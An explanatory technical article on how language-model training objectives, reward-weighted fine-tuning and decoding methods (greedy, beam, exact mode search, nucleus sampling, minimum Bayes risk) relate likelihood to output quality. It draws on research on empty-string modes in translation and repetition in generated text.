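# Can language model training specify good outputs without a direct evaluation function?

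## What the training objectives measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. During pretraining, it learns to predict trillions of words of writing from the web, books and other sources. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good responses, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. The finished system can translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs.

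A direct evaluation function would take a finished translation or answer and return a score. Pretraining has no such function, and neither does training on people's preferences, which has only a record of what people picked. Whether the learned probabilities or the preferences can replace one depends first on what each training objective measures.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an account for mathematicians, put the usual vocabulary in the tens of thousands. In next-token prediction, developers train the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Probabilities for single tokens are enough to fix the probability of a whole text, through the chain rule:

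P(x₁ x₂ x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁ x₂)

and so on for longer texts, where the bar means "given". If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the three together have probability 0.36. This product is the likelihood of the text. The single text with the highest likelihood is the mode.

Training for next-token prediction minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For the three tokens above, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3, or 0.34 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

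How low can the loss go? Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the model's distribution. Over a large amount of text the loss for a whole output x settles at

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

and this splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the text is. The second, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. *VJEPA* (2026) interprets the identity in terms of compression, with entropy as the average length of the best possible code for the data and the divergence as the extra length from using a code designed for another distribution.

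Training cannot change the entropy, which is a property of the text. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which uses the same loss in particle physics, calls it the irreducible loss. Training can only reduce the divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) proves this for small changes by moving q slightly away from p and showing that the loss rises. A different argument covers changes of any size. Because log z is never more than z − 1, −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 1 − 1 = 0. Baptista and colleagues conclude that if the family of language models is rich enough, the one with the lowest loss reproduces the true next-token probabilities at every position. A perfect next-token predictor therefore imitates both the good and bad parts of its training text perfectly.

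A small case makes the point concrete. Suppose that a question has a popular wrong answer, that 70% of the answers in the training text repeat this misconception, and that the other 30% are right. Treat each answer as one token. The loss then depends on how often the model gives the right answer:

| Model's probability for the right answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
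| 0.9 | 1.64 |
| 1 | infinite |

If 30% of the training text on a question gives the correct answer and the rest repeats a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3. The remaining loss is the entropy of the text, 0.61 nats. A model that is right nine times in ten has a loss 1.03 nats higher, which is worse than that of a model that repeats the misconception nine times in ten. A model that is always right has infinite loss because it gives the misconception probability zero.

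*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by expressing the cross-entropy loss in terms of rewards. It treats the model as picking a token and receiving a reward for it. The gradient of the loss is the same as if the dataset's token earned a reward inversely proportional to the probability the model gave it, and every other token earned zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the dataset's token is true, kind or well put.

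None of this means that a pretrained model is stuck at the average quality of the internet. The distribution p is partly the developers' own work. Baptista and colleagues describe how companies remove harmful material, duplicates and outliers from web data, and how they train several times with different proportions of prose, code and mathematics to raise scores on particular benchmarks. If a filter took out half of the misconceived answers in the example, the mix would become 54 to 46, and the best possible model would follow it there with no change to the loss function. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller set of chosen examples, keeps the loss and changes the data more drastically. In each case somebody decided what good text was before the loss came into play. (Many benchmarks come with answer keys, so the choice of data mix can bring a real test of correctness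 into pretraining by the back door.)

A model's estimate of what comes next also depends on the preceding words, and text that follows a careful worked example differs from text in general. Baptista and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, for 473 × 45 and got 21,385. With suitable examples in the prompt, the same model returned the correct answer, 21,285. This is only one multiplication, and the model is weak by current standards, but it illustrates how a prompt can select the better part of what a model has learned, although someone still has to know which part is better.

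### Scoring a finished answer

A direct evaluation function is a procedure that scores a finished output against a standard independent of the model and of people's expressed preferences. For example, the rules of chess determine who won a finished game, and a test suite passes or fails a program by comparing its outputs on a set of inputs with the outputs a correct program should produce. Answer keys and proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, are also direct evaluation functions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the simplest mathematical version, a verifier that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the output or how probable the output was.

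A direct evaluation function can measure only part of what makes an output good. A test suite passes a buggy program if no test triggers the bug, and an answer key gives full marks for a correct final number even if the calculation is muddled. Chess is unusual in avoiding this problem, because winning is the only standard.

The cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written. Applied to a new answer from the model, it gives only the answer's likelihood on a logarithmic scale. This number reflects how expected the answer was, and it would be different for another model, so the loss is not a direct evaluation function for outputs. Baptista and colleagues point out that nothing in next-token prediction rules out a response that contains 2 × 2 = 5. The probability of such a response may well be low, but no step of the method checks the arithmetic.

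Treating likelihood as a measure of quality can favor short or repetitive text. In the blog post *Wittgenstein says*, Michael Franke asks what people would say to one another if their only aim were to be predictable, and answers that they would say nothing or repeat one word. By the chain rule, each further token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1, so extending a text can never raise its likelihood. Franke offers this as a half-serious thought experiment about the origins of language, but researchers have found translation models whose most probable output is the empty string. The objection applies to ranking outputs by likelihood, not to pretraining, where the text is fixed and only the model can change.

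A learned evaluator is a model trained or prompted to score outputs, such as a reward model fitted to people's choices between responses. Like a verifier, it takes an output and returns a number, but a reward model's scores are based on the choices it was fitted to. If the people who made those choices liked confident prose, the model will probably score confident prose highly, and it has to extrapolate when scoring outputs unlike any they judged. The source of an evaluator's standard is a separate matter from its reliability, and a carefully built learned evaluator may well be more useful than a carelessly written test suite.

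### What a probability of 0.7 is a probability of

So far, q's only purpose has been to match the text. People also use a model's probabilities in other ways, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that researchers regularly confuse these uses. Its example is a coin biased toward heads. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to complete a sentence about the outcome of a toss. What probability should the model give to "heads"?

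On one reading, the model estimates the distribution of text. The right probability is then how often writers put "heads" in such a sentence, which need not be 60%. People may write "heads" more readily than "tails", and Wagner and Abend cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

Alternatively, the model estimates the distribution of events in the world, and the right probability is 0.6. Training on text produces this probability only if the text consists of faithful reports that mention each outcome as often as it happens. Ordinary writing doesn't meet this condition. Wagner and Abend mention a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely bother to say that a banana is yellow.

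When a model has to predict one best response, its accuracy is highest if it puts all the probability on the most likely outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always calls heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who calls heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model should therefore give heads a probability of 1, although that is badly wrong as a description of the coin.

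Small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a model's probabilities should represent. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows in real text. If the prompt is a question about which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. In an earlier study, Hu and Levy expected the two probabilities to agree and counted the gap against the models. Wagner and Abend think models should show this gap.

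Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to calibration, the property that answers given with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. Many studies find that chat models put more probability on their answers than their accuracy justifies. Wagner and Abend call this a "category error" by the researchers, because a system that aims at the best response should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, however shaky the guess. They also count the overconfidence as evidence for their account, but it fits equally well with the explanation that later training worsens estimates that were good before. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment to separate the two. Their argument that such a system need not be calibrated is stronger than their explanation of why chat models are overconfident. The argument also allows token probabilities to be useful in practice, since on questions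 that most writers get right, the frequency of an answer in text will roughly match its chance of being true.

Sampling from the text distribution can produce misleading answers when how often people make a claim differs from how likely it is to be true. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they were not sure. A model that copied those proportions would give one user in ten the fully confident answer that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend propose having the model include probabilities in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. The answer can then be accurate about an uncertain matter without implying certainty. They acknowledge that the percentages in models' answers are often poorly calibrated too, but cite one comparison in which these percentages were better calibrated than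 token probabilities.

### Getting a text out of the probabilities

A model outputs probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into text. The simplest rule is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling from a model that perfectly imitates its training data reproduces the training distribution, so in the earlier example 70% of the answers would be the misconception.

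Temperature adjusts how random the draw is. Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A lower temperature shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones, and a higher temperature does the reverse. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the misconception in the example rises from 70% to 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

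Greedy decoding can miss the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of likelihood 0.24, while the best text starting with B has likelihood 0.36. Finding the mode for certain would mean comparing every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of length 20. Beam search is the standard compromise. At each step, it extends the partial texts it has kept and then keeps a fixed number of the most likely results. In this example, a beam of two would have found the text starting with B.

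All of these rules use the model's own ranking of outputs. They can make the output more typical or more varied, but if the model's most likely answer is a misconception, a more thorough search will find that misconception more reliably.

### Adding a reward

Reinforcement learning can rank outputs differently from pretraining. The model writes a response, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. Baptista and colleagues note that, unlike pretraining, this requires the developer to generate text from the model during training, because the objective is an average over the model's own outputs.

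If the reward were the whole objective, the best policy would be to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect there may be many such responses, and then, as Dymetman observes, the objective cannot tell a model that knows one correct answer by heart from a model that spreads itself over all of them. Developers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the model that training starts from. (Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models leaves it out.) With q₀ for the reference model, R(y) for the reward of response y, and β for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

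Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q₀(y))

The solution takes a few lines, here in the form that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero:

R(y) − β (log(q(y)/q₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging, log q(y) equals log q₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence the optimum is

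q\*(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and describes the language-model literature as having largely rediscovered it.

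Suppose a reference model gives a bad response with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. At β = 0.5, the odds of the good response increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. They go from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which raises the probability of the good response to 0.45. At β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 0.86.

The effect of a given β depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that, with a reward of 0 or 1, reaching 90% correct takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. A correct response that starts out very rare can stay rare. If the only correct response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the optimum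 at β = 0.25 raises it to only about 55 in a million.

Dymetman also shows that the whole objective equals a constant minus β × KL(q ‖ q\*). Maximising a penalised reward therefore amounts to matching a distribution, as next-token prediction does, but with q\* as the target instead of the training text. The two distributions also swap places in the divergence. Pretraining averages over the data and heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something the data contains, whereas this objective averages over the model's own outputs and heavily penalises it for producing what q\* makes very unlikely. A real network may also be unable to represent q\* exactly, in which case training can only approximate it.

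The derivation puts no condition on the reward R. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the misconception 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. If an answer key gives the right answer a reward of 1, the formula raises that answer's probability from 30% to 76% at β = 0.5. Raters who believe the misconception might give it the reward of 1 instead, and the same formula would then raise its probability from 70% to 95% at the same β.

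## Translation models whose most probable output is empty

Machine translation is a good test of whether likelihood can replace a judgement of quality. A translation model trains on pairs of sentences with the usual cross-entropy loss, and it assigns a likelihood to every possible translation of a new sentence. Standard test sets include reference translations written by human translators, so researchers can compare the model's most probable output with a competent human translation. BLEU, a common metric, scores an output from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with the reference.

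For years, it was hard to check a translation model's most probable output because beam search only approximates it. Still, Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that widening the beam beyond a certain point produces worse translations, even though it finds more probable ones.

### Finding the true mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the mode. Adding a token always lowers a translation's likelihood, so once a partial translation is less likely than a finished one already found, the search can drop every translation that begins that way. The search started with beam search's output as the translation to compare against, and replaced it whenever it found a more likely finished translation. It extended each partial translation as far as possible before trying the next.

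They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, with a standard German translation model of the time:

| Search | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable output was the empty string. Greedy and beam search produced decent translations only because they failed to find the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne called this a "highly unsatisfactory conclusion".

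An empty output can be a model's most probable output even when its probability is very low. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give an example in *MAP's not dead yet*. (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, means searching for the mode, the most probable output.) Given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, their model gave the empty string a probability of 0.00037 and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" a probability of 0.000068. Random sampling would return the empty string about once in 2,700 draws. The rest of the probability is spread over so many wordings that none is as probable as the empty string.

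Other designs had the problem too. Stahlberg and Byrne found empty modes for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned Transformer, which was also the best translator of the four. The problem was worst for long sentences, and almost every mode was empty above 40 tokens. Requiring the translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source didn't help much, because many modes were then only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length. The bias is therefore toward short outputs in general, and it returns in some newer methods that favor outputs with high probability under a model. Dividing the log-likelihood by the length, a common fix, restored normal lengths, but exact search with this correction still scored slightly below plain beam search, at 36.4 against 37.0 BLEU on a subset of the sentences.

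Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search on a wider range of models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco.

| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese to English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | Ending a short story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
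| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The drop in empty modes from LLaMA to its fine-tuned versions makes sense, since the fine-tuning data always contained a full response. But some of the fine-tuned models' non-empty modes were still bad. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer.

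### How a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the empty outputs to errors in the distribution the model had learned. Yoshida and colleagues showed that even a model that learns its training distribution exactly can give the empty output the highest probability if the training data contains a little noise.

Suppose that a prompt has N good outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples are noise, drawn evenly from M bad outputs. A perfect model then gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. A bad output becomes the mode when

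ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

which rearranges to

ε > 1/(1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, more than 1/3 of the training examples must be bad before the most probable output is bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, Yoshida and colleagues suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good versions. With the same 10 bad outputs, the fraction of bad examples must stay below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the most probable output to be good. Even one bad training example in a trillion would make the most probable output bad, although sampling from the resulting model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

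Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. There are few of them, so each gets a large share of the noise's total probability. The empty string is an extreme case, with M = 1. A verbatim copy of the source sentence is another. Ott and colleagues found in 2018 that adding such copies to the training data made the search for likely translations go wrong more often.

The argument also explains why long sentences do worst. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, so the probability of the empty string would have to shrink exponentially to avoid being the most probable output. In the Chinese-to-English model it shrinks only moderately, so the empty string is the mode more often for longer sentences, even though its probability is lower.

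Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found further evidence for this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They trained models of the same design for translation and for correcting grammatical errors, where a sentence has few acceptable corrections. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply. Correction quality leveled off at a width of about 10 and stayed there. Beyond that width, beam search found the model's most probable correction for every sentence. That correction was a good answer, and the model gave it 40% of the probability on average.

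The derivation shows that a bad mode doesn't prove a model wrong, but real models may still have errors. Yoshida and colleagues give their own story model as an example. It gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, even though its training stories were much cleaner than translation data. They count that as definite model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

Noise can also ruin samples while leaving the mode intact. If each word in a collection of excellent 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10, a model that learns the collection perfectly will produce about ten misspellings per sampled story. The chance that a sample has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ (the paper misprints it as 10⁻¹⁰⁰). The mode has no misspellings, because at every position the correct spelling is more likely than any error. Mode-seeking therefore works better than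 sampling when the errors in the data vary, but worse when the same error keeps recurring.

### Searching among outputs of a fixed length

If only a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should leave a good output as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tried this by searching for the most likely output of a given length. For the Thai headline, the most likely output of 4 tokens was "Four people died" and the most likely of 10 was "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." The average score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares an output's meaning with the reference, rose from 27.7 for the most likely outputs of any length to 47.9 for the most likely outputs of 12 tokens. Thirty randomly selected story endings found in the same way were all grammatical and relevant.

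The translations were more often fluent than accurate. For a Chinese sentence with the reference translation "Leave your parents to me," the most likely 10-token translation was "Leave it to me to trust my parents." For another sentence, the model had a good short translation, "Now I'm your family", but the most likely 12-token translation was the same sentence with a hash sign at each end.

Exact search at a fixed length is slow, and Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. For longer outputs they adapted beam search. Bayes' rule gives the score of a partial text x, on the condition that the finished text will have some property a:

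score(x) = log P(x) + log P(a | x)

plus a constant. The language model supplies the first term, and a small classifier estimates the second. For translation, the property was a length set relative to the reference translation. LLaMA-7B's bad modes had several different faults, so there the property was a sufficiently high score from an existing reward model. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search in 30.5%.

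That is a real improvement for a model with no instruction training, but the standard for a good answer came from outside the language model. Someone had to notice that the outputs were too short and supply a sensible length, or use a reward model. Conditioning on a passed test is the limiting case of the reward formula in the previous section, with a reward of 1 for a pass and β approaching zero, so likelihood only ranks the outputs that pass.

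### Repetition and the likelihood trap

In open-ended writing, such as continuing a story or a news article, searching for the most probable text tends to produce repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.66% of texts with greedy decoding, 28.94% with beam search of width 16, and 0.28% of texts by human writers. In one example about a herd of unicorns, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit.

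Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, which keeps a loop going. Repetition in the training data also contributes. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that it correlated strongly with repetition in the model's output across five datasets. Wider beams loop less, but largely because their outputs are shorter. At widths of 64 and above, where the search is more thorough, GPT-2 returned an empty string for the unicorn prompt.

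Holtzman and colleagues measured the likelihood of human writing and ruled out, as the main explanation, that beam search had missed excellent text with an even higher probability. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and beam search's text 1.48, so the model gave a typical human token a probability of about 1/12 and a typical beam-search token about 2/3. People regularly choose words to which the model gives a low probability. They suggested that this is a property of communication, since speakers avoid stating the obvious.

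Sampling from the full distribution had the opposite fault and produced incoherent text, with a perplexity of 22.73. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of poor candidates, and although each is rarely chosen, together they are chosen often. This is an example of the misspelled-story problem. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and samples from those. It brought the perplexity down to 13.13, close to the human figure.

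In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes across the whole range of likelihoods. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations. The ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers called the likelihood trap. For a prompt about an automated phone menu, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a jumble of names and letters, one at −86 was an ordinary sentence, and one at −23 copied the prompt.

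Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so plain sampling rarely ends up there, whereas searching for the mode leads there by design. Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the rising part of the curve by building a sampler that favored likely texts and discarded any past the turning point. It did poorly against ordinary token-by-token methods. Although average quality rose with likelihood up to the turning point, likelihood was still not a good enough guide for choosing texts within that range.

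### The typical amount of information

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for why quality rises and then falls as text becomes more probable. In information theory, the information in a text y is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gives it. Less likely texts therefore contain more information, and the average over a model's own texts is the model's entropy. Meister and colleagues proposed that text seems human when its information is close to this average, because text with much more is hard to follow and text with much less is dull.

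A biased coin shows why the mode is so far from the average, even without noise or modeling error. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the single most likely sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. Real sequences therefore carry about 67 nats of information, give or take 2, while the mode carries 51. In practice, nobody tossing the coin would ever see the mode, and it would look nothing like the sequences they did see.

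Meister and colleagues tested the idea on text by generating stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, using several decoding rules, and collecting human ratings. The information content of the human-written references and the best-rated outputs clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated outputs often carried far less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range.

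This explains the bland and repetitive end of the curve well, but a text can have the right amount of information without being good. A false story can contain as much information as a true one, and Holtzman and colleagues found plain samples from a model incoherent, even though such samples have the right amount on average by definition.

### Wrong target or hidden target

Researchers have drawn two lessons from these results. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that maximizing likelihood is the wrong aim for open-ended text, and Meister and colleagues offered an explanation. Other researchers, working on translation, also stopped looking for the most probable output and instead chose the candidate that agrees best with a set of samples. Yoshida (2023), in the dissertation *Making the Most of your Model*, argues instead that the field has partly misunderstood the gap between likelihood and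 quality. In Yoshida's view, outputs that are both good and likely exist, but a small amount of noise hides them.

The disagreement is about whether the mode would be good without the noise. The results for short outputs support Yoshida's side, since the length-restricted translations and story endings were mostly fine. But a 12-token sentence can be both highly likely and normal more easily than a long text can. In the coin example, the distance between the mode and the average grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The mode is 2.6 standard deviations from the average after 10 tosses and about 8 after 100. Good modes at 12 tokens are therefore weak evidence about the mode of a 500-word story. The LLaMA experiment had longer outputs, but it compared guided beam search with ordinary beam search, not with sampling.

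An atypical text can still be good. An error-free story is very atypical of a collection of misspelled ones, but readers would prefer it. In most cases, the number of acceptable outputs seems to determine whether the mode, the most probable output, is a good choice. When there are few, as in grammar correction, it is. In translation, an empty output is often more probable than any good translation, but a length constraint can recover a fluent sentence. For long, open-ended text, the mode is probably the wrong target even if the training data is perfectly clean.

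### Mode-seeking on newer models

Recent tests use greedy decoding or beam search instead of the exact searches above, because exact search is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time. As far as Yoshida and colleagues knew in 2023, no one had found the modes of models larger than their 7-billion-parameter ones. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard in general. The proof uses a model that writes out a random candidate solution to a logic puzzle and stops one token sooner if the solution works. This makes working solutions twice as likely as the others, so anyone who could always find the mode could solve every such puzzle.

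Loops have come back in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models hardly looped, so Holtzman and colleagues were too pessimistic when they expected larger models with the same training objective to still loop.

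Pipis and colleagues compared a student model with the teacher whose outputs it trained on. The student looped in 30% of its greedy responses, the teacher in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so they attribute the difference to errors in learning. For example, a teacher might take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, its best guess is to give each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely move, at this step and at the next one like it. As with the low-entropy distractors, one easy option beats many scattered ones, but here the probability is scattered because the student is confused, not because the data is noisy. Raising the temperature largely stopped the loops, though the student's responses stayed much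 longer than the teacher's.

Beam search also still does badly at open-ended writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that human raters gave beam search an average of 2.00 out of 5 and human text 3.26. The paper also measures how often people choose words that common decoding rules exclude. Across five open models, sampling from the top 10 tokens would have excluded about 18% of the tokens that human writers used, and nucleus sampling at 90% would have excluded about 8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, the top-10 rule excluded 42.4% of tokens from content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12.0% from function words. This fits Holtzman and colleagues' observation that people repeatedly choose less likely but more informative words. A sampling rule based on the typical-information idea excluded almost exactly as many human choices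 as nucleus sampling, so the idea has been more useful as an explanation than as a way to recover the excluded words.

Translation systems still use beam search, but with deliberately narrow beams. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with the NLLB-200 model and found that roughly half of the languages gained from a beam of width 7. They didn't test wider beams because earlier work had shown that very wide ones don't help. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the typical width in production systems. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversational and creative systems.

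Likelihood is still useful for spotting poor outputs. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) compared the probability of answers with their correctness, as graded by a model judge, on 500 problems from each of three reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. The minimum log-probability for accepting an answer became a much better test of correctness as it was raised to about −2.5, but raising it further added little. The paper recommends using a minimum probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximizing probability.

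## Choosing the output that agrees best with other samples

Searching for a translation model's most probable output often finds an empty string, because good translations split their probability among many wordings. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids this by counting the probability of similar outputs toward each candidate's score. Researchers used the method for speech recognition and older translation systems in the early 2000s, and returned to it after the empty-string problem was discovered.

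### How the method works

The decoder draws a number of samples from the model for the same input. It then uses a similarity measure to compare every sample with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average score. For samples y₁ to y_S and a similarity measure u, the output is the sample h that maximizes

(1/S) × Σ u(h, yₛ)

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the result as the most central point among the samples. The average estimates the expected utility of h, Σ P(y) u(h, y), which is how similar h would be on average to an output drawn from the model. If the model translates roughly as people do, it also estimates how well h would match a human translation, although nobody has to supply one. (Bayes risk is a statistician's term for expected loss, and minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing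 the utility.)

Suppose the empty string has a probability of 4% and 48 good translations have 2% each. Let the similarity be 1 between identical outputs, 0.8 between two different good translations, and 0 between a good translation and the empty string. The expected utilities are then

- empty string: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04
- any good translation: 0.02 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.772

The empty string is the mode, but every good translation agrees much better with the other samples. With these similarities, the empty string would need about 45% of the probability to score highest on agreement, but just over 2% is enough to make it the mode.

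If the similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for everything else, the empty string scores 0.04 and each good translation scores 0.02, so the empty string is chosen again. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, point out that searching for the mode is therefore a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, one whose similarity measure scores near matches as 0.

### Is the mode a fair summary of the model?

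Eikema and Aziz argued that when a model's most probable translation is empty, this is evidence against searching for the most probable translation, and much weaker evidence against the model. A model's most probable translation can be short even when most of the probability is spread over longer ones.

To check what kinds of translations the models did make likely, the researchers trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and compared samples from them with human translations of held-out sentences. The samples were about the right length, and in most cases their words and word order fit the training data about as well as the human translations did. Beam search outputs were usually too short and fit less well.

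The models also spread probability over a very large number of translations. For Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the probability on average. The empty string appeared among the samples for at most a third of the test sentences in any language pair, and for those sentences it appeared only about once per 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

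They then tried minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples per sentence. The similarity measure was METEOR, a metric that matches an output's words against a reference. These are the METEOR scores on the test sentences, with the last column showing the best of the 30 samples as chosen with the human translation in hand:

| Languages | Single sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best sample |
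|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The method beat beam search when training data was scarce but did worse when it was plentiful. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because METEOR was used both to choose the outputs and to score them.

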